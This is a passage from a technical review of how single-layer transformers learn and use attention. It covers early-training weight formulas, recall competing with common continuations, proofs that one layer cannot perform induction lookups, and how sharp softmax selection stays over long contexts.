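Most heads also do more than one thing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that one head in another language model, which attends mainly to the previous token, gives that token only around 60% of its attention. Work on models with only one layer has tended to use narrower tasks. For example, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the same two tables to small models that must complete a sentence with the right name.

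### The weights early in training

Reading the tables shows what a finished layer contains but not how the text produced it. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) derives formulas for the weights early in training, using only statistics of the text. The transformer it studies has a residual connection, one head per layer and a trainable score for each relative distance, but no feed-forward layer. Every token has its own dimension, so each weight matrix is a table over the vocabulary. All the weights start at or very near zero and train together by gradient descent.

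The formulas combine three statistics, each of which is a table over pairs of tokens:

- **Bigram.** The entry for i and j is P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/K, where K is the vocabulary size. It is positive if j follows i more often than a uniform guess would predict.
- **Interchangeability.** If B is the bigram table, this is BᵀB. Two tokens have a large entry if they tend to follow the same words, as "car" and "truck" do, and the entry is larger for frequent tokens.
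- **Context.** The entry for i and j measures how much of the text before i consists of j. It is the average share of j in the context, counted only where i comes next, minus 1/K times the average share of j in all contexts.

For example, a corpus of two equally common sentences, "pond has fish" and "nest has bird", has five distinct tokens and two predictions per sentence. "Has" makes up half of the tokens from which the model predicts, and "fish" follows it half the time, so the bigram entry for "has" followed by "fish" is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5/5 = 0.15.

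| Statistic | Tokens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | "fish" after "has" | 0.15 |
| Bigram | "pond" after "has" | −0.10 |
| Interchangeability | "fish" and "bird" | 0.028 |
| Interchangeability | "fish" and "has" | −0.035 |
| Context | "pond" before "fish" | 0.05 |
| Context | "nest" before "fish" | −0.075 |

Let C be the context table. After s steps with learning rate η, the leading terms are

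output matrix ≈ s η B

value matrix ≈ [s(s − 1)/2] η² CᵀBᵀ

query-key matrix ≈ n(s) η⁴ Q

where n(s) is 0 for the first two steps, 2 after three steps and 11 after four. To build Q, one goes through every position in the text and scores each context token by how much it would help to predict the actual next token, given the early value and output matrices. After subtracting the average score at that position, one assigns each score to the pair of query token and context token, and averages over the corpus. Attention therefore moves towards tokens that already help the prediction.

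### Why attention forms last

As in the other studies of joint training, attention lags behind the output weights, but here it does so without separate training stages or a special kind of data. When all the weights start at zero, the first step changes only the output matrix, by an amount of order η.

The gradient for the value matrix contains the output matrix as a factor, so the value matrix first moves at the second step, by an amount of order η². The gradient for the query-key matrix contains both the output and value matrices as factors, so the query-key matrix first moves at the third step, by an amount of order η⁴. After ten steps with a learning rate of 0.005, the multipliers for the output, value and query-key matrices are about 0.05, 0.001 and 0.0000005.

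This order also means that the layer begins with bigram prediction, which fits the behaviour of full language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews work that found that these models' predictions correlate highly with the frequencies of short word sequences early in training.

### What the early formulas can and cannot learn

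The product of the early value and output matrices describes how an attended token changes the logits. It is proportional to CᵀBᵀB, the context table followed by the interchangeability table. Attending to "pond" therefore raises the logits of words that are interchangeable with the words that tend to come after "pond".

In the two-sentence corpus, this fails to separate "fish" from "bird". Both always follow "has", so their interchangeability entries are identical and attending to "pond" changes both logits by the same amount. If all the weights start at exactly zero, this symmetry never breaks, and the layer predicts "fish" and "bird" equally often after "pond has" however long it trains. The walker that always moves clockwise posed the same kind of problem. In real text, two words rarely have exactly the same predecessors, but the early weights will still separate close substitutes only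 weakly.

The formulas also give a plausible explanation of how copying heads begin to form. Words tend to recur within a document, so a word often has a large context entry with itself, and its interchangeability with itself is never negative. The product of these two entries is one term in the sum that determines how attending to a word changes that word's own logit. Other terms can outweigh it, so the product alone doesn't establish that copying will arise.

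### How well the formulas match trained models

The theorem covers up to √T/4 layers, where T is the length of the training sequences, so it applies to a single layer when T is at least 16. Im and colleagues also prove the one-layer case separately. The leading terms are the same in every layer.

However, for three layers, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate η of 0.005, the guarantee covers only the first five steps. The general theorem also requires η to be at least 1/T, and under that condition its error bound for the query-key matrix is more than 100 times as large as the leading term. The one-layer theorem has no lower limit on η, so its bound can be informative if η is small enough. At practical learning rates, the support for the query-key formula comes from experiments.

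Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, restricted to the 3,000 most common words, and measured the cosine similarity between the trained weights and the formulas. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 for any type of matrix during 100 epochs, or about 3,200 steps. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights moved further from the formulas, but all the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

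By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the loss from guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. That is still as high as the loss from guessing uniformly among about 210 words, so even the longest run tests the formulas on a model that predicts poorly.

After the run with the larger learning rate, Im and colleagues removed the leading term from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again.

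| Leading term removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.35 |
| Query-key matrix of one layer | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| Value matrix of one layer | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

The model depended heavily on what the attended tokens contributed, but hardly at all on its learned preferences among them. At this stage it combined bigram prediction with something close to a plain average over the context. The selective heads that Elhage and colleagues describe must form later in training, or in training runs that make more progress.

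The learned associations are recognisable as well. In the bigram table for TinyStories, "red" goes with "ball", "dress" and "truck". The layer treats "happy" as interchangeable with "sad" and "excited". The context table links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "water".

Im and colleagues tested the formulas on Pythia-1.4B, a practical language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. It has feed-forward layers and many heads per layer, so its matrices can't be compared with the formulas directly. The researchers instead checked whether the same tokens were similar in the model and under the formulas, using statistics from 100,000 web texts. Early in training, the token representations agreed strongly with the formulas in every layer. The attention weights, averaged over heads, also agreed in every layer except the first.

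That exception matters here because only the first layer reads the token embeddings directly, as a single layer would. Later in training, the weights drifted away from the formulas, starting with the earlier layers. Individual heads also diverged from one another. Im and colleagues examined three layers head by head, and the middle one specialised fastest.

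## How does the layer choose between a common continuation and a word from the context?

Suppose a text reads "Anna wrote to Bob. Today she gives a book to". In English, "the" follows "to" far more often than "Bob" does, so bigram prediction gives "the". "Bob" is also a good prediction here because it followed "to" earlier in the text, but the layer can predict it only by attending to that context.

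Trained models predict both common continuations and words from the context. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, gave GPT-2 small the text "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The model's four most probable next tokens were "Mary", "them", "the" and "John". "Them" and "the" don't occur in the text, so they must come from what the model learned about English in general.

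### A recall task with a competing answer

Chen and colleagues study this competition with a synthetic task. The vocabulary has N ordinary tokens and one noise token. One ordinary token is the trigger, the counterpart of "to". Each sequence has its own randomly drawn answer, the counterpart of "Bob". The noise token is the same in every sequence, like "the". Each trigger is followed by the answer with probability 1 − α or by the noise token with probability α. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model predicts the next token.

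The last draw doesn't depend on anything earlier, so no model can predict which of the two tokens will come. To make the best prediction, the model has to give the noise token a probability of α and the answer a probability of 1 − α.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer after each attention layer. They used 65 characters with letter statistics from Shakespeare, sequences of 256 tokens and α = 0.5. Within about five steps, the model gave the noise token a probability close to 1. It then more slowly learned to recall the answer, and the noise token's probability settled near 0.5. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, the probability of the answer rose to about 0.98.

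The second attention layer attended to earlier copies of the answer that followed a trigger, but not to noise tokens that followed one. A model trained without noise attended to whatever followed the trigger. After further training on data with noise, it stopped attending to the noise token.

Recall normally takes two layers, because the first has to copy each token's predecessor into its vector before an induction head in the second can search for tokens that followed "to". For their theory, Chen and colleagues build this first step into the input. Each position's vector is the sum of the token's embedding and a separate embedding of the token before it. The vector for "Bob" therefore already encodes that "to" came before it, and a single attention layer can match the query "to" against the previous-token embedding and read "Bob" from the token's own embedding.

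### Why the common continuation comes first

The one-layer model in the theory has a linear feed-forward layer that takes only the last position as input. This layer amounts to a table that maps the last token to a prediction of the next, like the bigram path in Elhage and colleagues' models. The theory therefore contrasts this direct path from the last token with a path that uses the whole context through attention.

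All the trained weights start at zero. Every training sequence ends in the trigger, so every example updates the same entries of the feed-forward table. The noise token comes next in a fraction α of the examples, while each ordinary token comes next in about (1 − α)/N of them. With a step size of 1, the first step makes the noise token's logit about α higher than all the others.

Attention is still uniform, so the value matrix receives an average over the whole context. Each ordinary token makes up about 1/N of that average, and the value matrix contributes about α/N to the noise token's lead. For N = 65 and α = 0.5, this is about 0.008, compared with 0.5 for the other contribution.

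Random variation between examples adds to the difference. The number of examples the feed-forward layer needs for a reliable signal grows only logarithmically with the vocabulary, while the number the value matrix needs is roughly proportional to N. The query-key matrix's gradient is zero in the first step, so attention again learns last.

A second theorem describes attention's first training step after the feed-forward layer has learned the noise token. With unlimited data, this step raises the scores of positions that follow a trigger and, among those positions, scores ordinary tokens above the noise token. The guaranteed differences in score are only of order 1/N³ and 1/N⁴, so the theorem establishes the initial direction of training but not the sharp pattern in the experiment.

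In an appendix, Chen and colleagues explain why attention avoids the noise token. At this stage the model still gives the noise token too little probability, so training moves attention towards context tokens that raise the noise token's logit. The early value matrix links every context token to the noise output in proportion to how often that token occurs. The noise token is rarer than the others, with a share of α/N compared with 1/N, so attending to it raises that logit least.

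This argument depends on the noise token being rare. Chen and colleagues note that the result would reverse if the noise token were more common than the other tokens. "The" is the most common word in English, so the argument can't explain why a language model's attention would avoid it.

### Tests on pretrained models

Chen and colleagues looked for the same order of learning in Pythia-1B, using 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John. From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model consistently predicted "the". After step 2,000, it began to predict the right name instead.

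They then weakened one feed-forward layer with LASER, a method from 2023 that replaces a weight matrix with a low-rank approximation. For the name task, they kept 0.8% of the rank of one matrix in layer 11 of 16. At step 14,000, this raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", a similar cut in the last layer lowered the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30.

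These tests show that some feed-forward weights favour "the", but they only loosely match the synthetic task. In the store sentence, the word that earlier followed "to" is "a", so the synthetic rule would return "a", not "Mary". In the other example, "Spain" doesn't occur in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights. "The" isn't a mistake in that example either, since the full model continued with "the north of Spain".

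Chen and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one or eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | One example, full model | One example, truncated | Eight examples, full model | Eight examples, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
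| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

Truncation helped with one example but hurt with eight, the standard number. The researchers searched for the best layer and rank for the Pythia and GPT-2 tasks, so those gains show the effect of a well-chosen truncation, not of weakening feed-forward layers in general.

### An optimal solution in one layer

For a model with both attention and a feed-forward layer, Chen and colleagues' theorems cover only the first steps of training. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, study what such a model can eventually reach. They also include the previous token in each input vector, so the layer again doesn't need the two-step lookup. In their version, every context contains the trigger followed by the answer at least once, and only the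 answer or the noise token ever follows a trigger. The theory otherwise allows any distribution of words and any α between 0 and 1.

Their construction uses linear attention, which has no softmax. The query-key matrix gives a score of λ to every position where the answer follows the trigger, and 0 to all other positions, including those with the noise token. If the trigger–answer pair occurs C times, the logits are

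answer: λC

noise token: λC + ln(α/(1 − α))

every other token: 0

Attention supplies the first logit, and the feed-forward layer supplies the second. With 60 tokens besides the noise token, α = 0.8 and λC = 10, the noise token gets a probability of 0.7996 and the answer gets 0.1999, while the other 59 tokens share 0.0005. As λ grows, the probabilities of the noise token and the answer approach α and 1 − α, which is the best possible prediction.

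To keep the noise token and the answer in the right proportion, the feed-forward layer needs the attention output as well as the last token. The answer's logit rises with the number of copies C, so the noise token's logit has to rise with it. Even in this ideal solution, the feed-forward layer doesn't store the common continuation as a fixed response to the trigger.

For training, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang keep the constructed form of all the matrices. They estimate α by counting how often the noise token comes next in the training data, then use normalised gradient descent to train the single number λ. With steps of length η, λ is simply ηt after t steps. With probability at least 1 − δ over M training sequences, the expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most

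ln(2/δ) / (2M·(min(α, 1 − α) − √(ln(2/δ)/(2M)))) + (N − 1)e^(−ηt)

The first term comes from estimating α from a finite sample, and the second shrinks exponentially with training. For N = 60, α = 0.2, M = 2,048, η = 0.1 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.008 at 95% confidence, compared with an optimal loss of 0.50. But the construction fixes in advance where the layer attends, and training only determines how strongly it responds. The fast rate therefore doesn't show how quickly an ordinary layer would learn the lookup.

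### Does the layer recall words it has never had to recall before?

The constructed layer handles a word that was never an answer in training as well as it handles the others, because its attention score depends on the token before a position and not on which ordinary word stands there. Without noise, with N = 60 and η = 0.1, the theorem guarantees such a word a probability of at least 0.5 after 41 steps.

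Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang compared 13 models on data with 60 tokens, five triggers and four possible answers. With noise, six of the seven models whose feed-forward layer received the attention output reached the optimal loss, compared with one of the six whose feed-forward layer received only the last position. An ordinary softmax layer with freely trained matrices also reached the optimal loss when the learning rate was large enough and the feed-forward layer received the attention output.

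The constructed softmax models failed because the answer's logit can't exceed 1 when the attention weights sum to 1 and the value matrix is the identity. Without noise, the answer's probability among 60 tokens is then at most 0.044.

Only the models with the full construction handled new answers reliably. In freely trained models, the loss on new answers grew during training. Models with a freely trained query-key matrix and the other matrices in their constructed form generalised only to a limited extent.

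The training data may be partly responsible for this failure. In the experiments, each context contained only one of the four answer words, and it was always the correct one. A layer could find that word and ignore the trigger, but it would then fail when the answer was any other word. This shortcut doesn't work in Chen and colleagues' task, where any ordinary token can be the answer and can also appear when it isn't. The failure shows that gradient descent doesn't always find the general rule, but it might if the training data had more possible answers.

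A theorem in the same paper points to a similar problem. It considers data with one trigger, two possible answers and the same word before the final trigger in every sequence. If gradient descent trains the whole query-key matrix from zero, the theorem gives a cosine of about 0.58 between the learned matrix's limiting direction and the constructed matrix. The exact figure may be wrong because the published proof omits how training changes the scores of the other words. The two directions still differ, because training can't distinguish the final trigger from the word that always precedes it and relies on both equally, which alone keeps the cosine at or below 0.71.

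### How clean is the division of labour?

Where the model stores the common continuation depends on the design of its feed-forward layers. In Chen and colleagues' main two-layer model, removing the second feed-forward layer leaves nearly perfect recall, but removing the first makes the model predict the noise token with high probability. When they made the second feed-forward layer linear, removing either one improved recall, and removing the first improved it more.

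A model trained without any feed-forward layer has to store both continuations in its attention layers. Chen and colleagues analyse a single matrix that maps each of two possible answers to the next-token logits. The full matrix learns to predict the noise token with probability α, where α is between 0.2 and 0.4. Keeping only the matrix's largest singular value makes the noise probability shrink towards zero as 1/√t, where t is training time. The matrix therefore stores the two continuations in different directions.

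This separation was much less useful in a trained two-layer model without feed-forward layers. Keeping 5% of the rank of one matrix in the first attention layer improved recall slightly, but keeping 1% destroyed it.

In one-layer models trained without constraints, attention and the feed-forward layer also separate their roles imperfectly. In Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's experiments with α = 0.2 and 0.5, attention favoured the answer as expected, but the feed-forward layer didn't always favour the noise token. At α = 0.8, the feed-forward layer favoured the noise token, but attention no longer focused entirely on the answer. Restricting the feed-forward layer to the constructed form restored the separation.

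*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can answer every question in a synthetic fact-recall task if either layer has enough parameters. The two layers can also work together. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), attention learns to infer a relation from the context, and a frozen feed-forward layer, built by hand to store facts, supplies the answer.

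Both theories of the noisy recall task also assume that all the embeddings are perpendicular. Because every token has one embedding for itself and another for its role as predecessor, this takes at least twice as many dimensions as tokens. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single layer with random embeddings and finite data. The task there is to find one informative token and map it to that token's label, so no common continuation competes with the right answer.

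The noise in both theories is also simpler than in English. A single token stands for "the", and it appears with the same probability α whatever the context. In real text, the rest of the sentence affects whether "the" or a name comes next. For example, "the" is more likely after "Anna returned the library book to" than after "Anna whispered the secret to". Both end in "to", so a table indexed only by the last token would give the same prediction for each, and attention has to help predict the common continuation too.

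## What can a single layer not learn?

In both theories of the noisy recall task, each input vector already includes the previous token. Without this information, a single layer cannot efficiently look up what followed an earlier token.

The lookup is called the induction task. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses a version in which the correct output is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. After "Anna wrote to Bob. Today she gives a book to", the answer is "Bob". The rule is the same for any pair of words.

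An attention head that performs this lookup is an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by running a model on a repeated random sequence of tokens. An induction head attends to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

### A failure with five tokens

The contexts (a, b, c, d, a) and (a, c, b, d, a) contain the same tokens and end in the same token. A layer without positions therefore makes the same prediction for both, but the correct answer is b for the first and c for the second.

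Position vectors make the two contexts different, but b's key still contains nothing about the token before it. An induction head needs that information because it has to attend to b when b follows a. An attention score depends on the query, the context token and their positions. The token b is second in both (a, b, d, c, a) and (d, b, a, c, a), so it gets the same score, although it is the answer only in the first.

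For a layer with one head and a linear prediction head, four contexts are enough to prove that positions don't solve the problem:

| Context | Answer |
|---|---|
| a, b, d, c, a | b |
| d, c, a, b, a | b |
| a, c, d, b, a | c |
| d, b, a, c, a | c |

The logit of b minus the logit of c, multiplied by the softmax denominator, is a sum with one term for each position, and each term depends only on the position and the token there. A residual connection doesn't change this, because the last token is always a. The denominator is positive, so the sum must be positive for the first two contexts and negative for the last two. But taken together, the first two contexts have the same tokens in the same positions as the last two, so the sums for the first two add up to the same total as the sums for the last two. No weights can therefore get all four contexts right, however wide the layer is.

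More heads or a feed-forward layer can overcome this. For example, the value vectors could have a separate entry for every combination of position and token. Uniform attention would then pass a complete copy of the context to the feed-forward layer, which could do the lookup. However, the vectors must grow with the length of the context.

### Why the layer has to grow with the context

Sanford and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Let h be the number of heads, m the embedding dimension, p the number of bits of precision and n the context length. If a one-layer transformer solves the induction task for every sequence drawn from a three-symbol alphabet, hmp must grow at least linearly with n.

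The proof uses a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of k bits and Bob has a position in that string. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at his position. The message needs at least k bits. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would name the wrong bit for one of them at any position where they differ.

A one-layer transformer that solves the induction task would give Alice and Bob a way to solve INDEX:

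1. They imagine a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with Bob's symbols, followed by a final "?". Bob's symbol is "?" just before the bit he wants and 0 everywhere else. If Alice has 1011 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?. The token that followed the earlier "?" is 0, which is the bit Bob wants.
2. Each head outputs a weighted average. Its numerator and denominator are sums over tokens, so both split into a part that Alice can calculate and a part that Bob can calculate.
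3. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of her own value vectors, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of the sum of her exponentials, which is one more.
4. Bob adds his part, completes the calculation and reads off the answer.

Alice sends h(m + 1) numbers, each with a number of bits proportional to p. The total must be at least k bits, and n = 2k + 1, so the bound follows. It holds for any positional encoding and any function that turns the attention output into a prediction, so adding a feed-forward layer of any size after attention can't remove the limit.

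Two layers are enough with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows only as log n, provided the vocabulary has at most n tokens. For a context of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. This is why Sanford and colleagues say a single layer must be exponentially larger.

The bound is about growth, however, and excludes little at practical sizes. Each head in the original transformer had value vectors of length 64, so with eight heads Alice would send 520 numbers. At 16-bit precision, the published proof needs about 64 bits for each number, a total of 33,280. This rules out a layer of that size only for contexts of more than about 67,000 symbols. With a vocabulary of 37,000, each token carries about 15 bits, so the same argument rules it out above about 4,400 tokens. If a layer of this size fails on a context of a few hundred tokens, the theorem can't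 be the whole explanation.

The theorem also requires a correct answer for every sequence, but allowing some mistakes doesn't help much. By a standard result in information theory, Alice still needs about 0.53k bits if her string is random and Bob may be wrong 10% of the time. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), communication arguments also show that a small single layer can't check whether brackets in a long sequence are properly nested.

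### How two layers do it

Two layers solve the task because the first layer copies each token's predecessor into that token's vector. In (a, b, c, d, a), the second layer can then find b, whose vector records a as its predecessor, and copy b. In (a, c, b, d, a), the same search finds c.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough, without a feed-forward layer. The first layer can attend by position alone, and the second by similarity between tokens alone. A single layer can perform either kind of attention, but it cannot use the result of one to compute the scores of the other.

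### What happens in training

Olsson and colleagues measured, throughout the training of language models of different sizes, how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference shows how much a model benefits from a longer context. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means the probability of the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period.

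Unlike the models with more layers, the one-layer model never formed induction heads, and a longer context never improved its predictions much. In small models with several attention layers but no feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated nearly all of the improvement from longer context.

The new ability also caused the expected kind of error. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

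In a two-layer model that learns the lookup, the first layer starts out making predictions like a single layer and ends up mainly preparing the input for the second. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output but left the second layer's input intact. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the first layer's heads had helped to reduce the loss directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams.

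### Learning a new Markov chain from the context

The simplest lookup copies a single token. If the current token has occurred many times, a good prediction combines the tokens that came after each occurrence. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies this with Markov chains that have two or three states. Unlike in the work on fixed chains, each sequence comes from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the context.

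With k states, the estimate that j follows i is

(number of times j followed i + 1) / (number of times anything followed i + k)

The sequences 0101010 and 0001110 both contain four 0s and three 1s and end in 0. In the first, 1 followed 0 three times out of three, so the estimated probability that 1 comes next is 4/5. In the second, 1 followed 0 once out of three times, so the estimate is 2/5. A layer without positions can count tokens, but it can't count the adjacent pairs that the estimate requires.

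The two-layer models in these experiments went through three phases. They first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each token had occurred in the context, and finally, after a rapid drop in the loss, predicted from pairs of consecutive tokens. A one-layer transformer never reached the third phase. By the end of training, the first layer of the two-layer models attended to the previous token, and the second attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

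The layers also depended on each other during training. Edelman and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the second layer starts learning to match tokens in the first step, and the first layer gets a useful signal about the previous position only after that. Training was much faster on chains where token counts alone did not help prediction, which suggests that learning the simpler solution based on counts delays learning the better one.

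*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why training can stay at the simpler solution for so long. For a simplified two-layer model, the paper proves that the gradient at this solution vanishes in the limit of long sequences and large weights. Near the solution, small changes to the weights affect the prediction only through the last few tokens, or not through any particular token. The gradient then depends only on errors that remain after averaging over everything earlier, and the simpler prediction is already right on average. A two-layer model stuck at this solution predicts much as a one-layer model would, so a stalled loss alone doesn't show that a model has too few layers.

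### How much depth longer patterns need

If the next token depends on the last k tokens, the model must find earlier places where the same k tokens occurred and collect the tokens that followed. A mechanism that does this is called a k-th order induction head. With k heads in the first layer, each head can copy one of the k previous tokens, and a second layer can match them all at once.

Edelman and colleagues found that models with a single head per layer couldn't do better than predicting from pairs of tokens on chains of order 2. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, trained single-head models for longer. Their two-layer models learned chains up to order 4, and their three-layer models learned chains up to order 8, the highest order tested. Longer training may not fully explain the difference, since Edelman and colleagues' models had no feed-forward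 layers.

The table lists constructions that are known to be sufficient. The last two come from *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025).

| Source | Attention layers | Heads | Feed-forward layers and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 2 | k in the first layer | No |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | About log₂(k + 1) | 1 per layer | No |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 per layer | Yes |
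| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 2, then 1 | Yes |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 per layer | Yes |

In the second row, each layer doubles the number of tokens that each vector covers, so a vector covers two tokens after one layer, four after two, and so on. The published number of layers is log₂(k + 1), rounded up. For k = 1 this gives one layer, which would contradict the bound of Sanford and colleagues, so the formula probably omits the final layer that does the matching.

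The constructions with feed-forward layers instead pack k tokens into one vector. Attention gives each token three times the weight of the one after it. If the context ends in "a b", the code for the last two tokens is 0.75a + 0.25b. If a token followed an earlier "a b", its two predecessors have the same code, so the cosine between the codes is 1. The cosine is 0.95 for a token that followed "a a" and 0.6 for one after "b a". Multiplying these cosines by a large enough constant makes the softmax select only exact matches.

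Each position needs two codes, one that includes its own token and one that covers only earlier tokens. Rajaraman and colleagues compute the codes in separate layers and compare them in a third. In the two-layer version, attention computes only the code for the earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layer derives the other code from it by removing the oldest token and adding the current one. The feed-forward layer can identify the oldest token because that token always has more than two thirds of the weight.

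These codes need high precision. For k = 8, two codes that differ only in the most recent token can have a cosine of 0.9999998, so the scores would have to be multiplied by tens of millions to separate them. Training therefore may not find the weights that solve the task, even though they exist. For order 3, though, a trained two-layer model did show the predicted pattern, with first-layer attention that rose over the three previous positions and was zero beyond them.

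The training theorem in *What One Cannot, Two Can* covers only order 1 and a reduced model. Gradient descent first trains the first layer's attention to positions, then a single number that sets how sharply the second layer selects. Edelman and colleagues describe the opposite sequence, but in the reduced model the second layer's rule for matching tokens is built in from the start.

### Putting the previous token into the input

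One layer is enough if each key already contains information about the preceding token, as in the noisy recall task. The size bound doesn't apply then, because the vectors for Alice's bits would also depend on Bob's symbols, and she couldn't calculate her part of the sums without knowing his position.

Olsson and colleagues used this exception to test their explanation. They pointed out that the failure of one-layer models was weak evidence by itself, because such models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. They therefore changed the keys and left the number of layers alone. In each head, the new key for position j was

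s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

where s is a trainable number between 0 and 1. The layer can then match on the previous token and still copy the current token's value. With this change, one-layer models did learn to benefit from a longer context, and models with two or more layers learned it earlier. The missing information about the previous token, and not the lack of depth as such, was therefore what had held the one-layer models back. This repair reaches back only one token, so longer patterns would need more tokens in each key.

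### Generating intermediate steps

A single layer can also do more if it runs several times and each output becomes part of the next input. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* shows this on a different task. The context contains points on a sphere, each labelled 1 or −1, and the layer must give a new point the majority label of its K nearest neighbours.

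For K = 1, attention can select the nearest point and copy its label. For odd K of 3 or more and at least K + 2 points, the paper proves that no fixed set of parameters gives the right answer for every input in one pass. On the inputs in the proof, the output is a weighted vote plus an amount that doesn't depend on the labels. Each point's weight depends on its distance and its place in the sequence, but not on how many other points are closer.

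Suppose K = 3 and the three nearest neighbours are one near point and two farther points. The two farther points must be able to outvote the near one. If two other points then move closer than all three, the near point becomes the third nearest and the two farther points no longer count. When the two new neighbours disagree, the near point must decide the vote whatever the labels of the two farther points, so its weight must be greater than their combined weight. The original three points haven't moved, so their weights are the same as before, and the two conditions can't both hold.

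Over repeated passes, the layer selects one neighbour per pass. Each pass outputs a vector containing the running total of the labels and a record of the points selected so far. A point's score is α times its similarity to the new point, plus a penalty β if the layer has already selected it. With β = −2α, any selected point ranks below every remaining one. The example below has three points with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and labels of 1, −1 and −1.

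| Pass | Score of point 1, divided by α | Score of point 2, divided by α | Score of point 3, divided by α | Total after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0.2 | −1 |

The final total is negative, so the majority label is −1.

The paper proves that gradient descent finds this solution from W = 0 when the value matrix is fixed and the training points are uniformly distributed on the sphere. Although training covers only the first pass, α and −β grow without limit and β/α approaches −2, as the later passes require. In an experiment with 20 points in 10 dimensions, accuracy approached 100% for K = 1, 3 and 5. Models with the same architecture that were trained to answer in one pass did substantially worse for K = 3 and K = 5.

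One layer could also solve the induction task with repeated passes. In (a, b, c, d, a), the first pass could find the earlier a and output its position, 1. The second pass could use that output as its query, attend to position 2 and copy b. In INDEX, this corresponds to letting Bob send a message first. He could tell Alice his position in about log₂ k bits, and she could reply with one bit.

However, the nearest-neighbour layer adds a whole vector to its context after each pass, and it is trained with an explicit target for that vector. A language model adds only one token from its vocabulary, so it would have to write out its running total and its record of selected points as text. Ordinary text rarely contains such intermediate results, so next-token training would seldom reward a layer for producing them.

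## Does the selection stay sharp in long contexts and large models?

The theorem on hard retrieval applies to a fixed context as the query-key weights grow without limit. A trained model has fixed weights, and its context may be much longer than any in the training data.

Suppose one token's attention score is d higher than that of each of n other tokens. The softmax gives it

weight = e^d / (e^d + n) = 1 / (1 + n e^(−d))

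With d = 5, the weight is 0.99 against one other token but only about 0.13 against 1,000. A weight of 0.9 against n other tokens requires d = ln(9n), which is about 9.1 for 1,000 other tokens and 16.0 for a million.

Whether training produces such a gap depends on the length of the training contexts. Take gradient flow from W = 0 on a single context with one correct token and n different wrong ones, all with perpendicular embeddings of length 1. The gap then follows

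n d + e^d = 1 + (n + 1) t

When n = 1, as in the two-token example, reaching a gap of 9.1 takes a training time of about 4,500. When n = 1,000, it takes only about 18, because the many wrong tokens keep the loss high until the gap is wide. The difficulty is therefore mainly in moving from short training contexts to longer ones.

The effect of a longer context also depends on how often the selected token appears in it. If the selected token makes up one in every thousand tokens and d = 5, its copies together get a weight of about 0.13, whether the context has a thousand tokens or a million. If it occurs only once, its weight falls toward zero as the context grows.

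### Why attention must spread out

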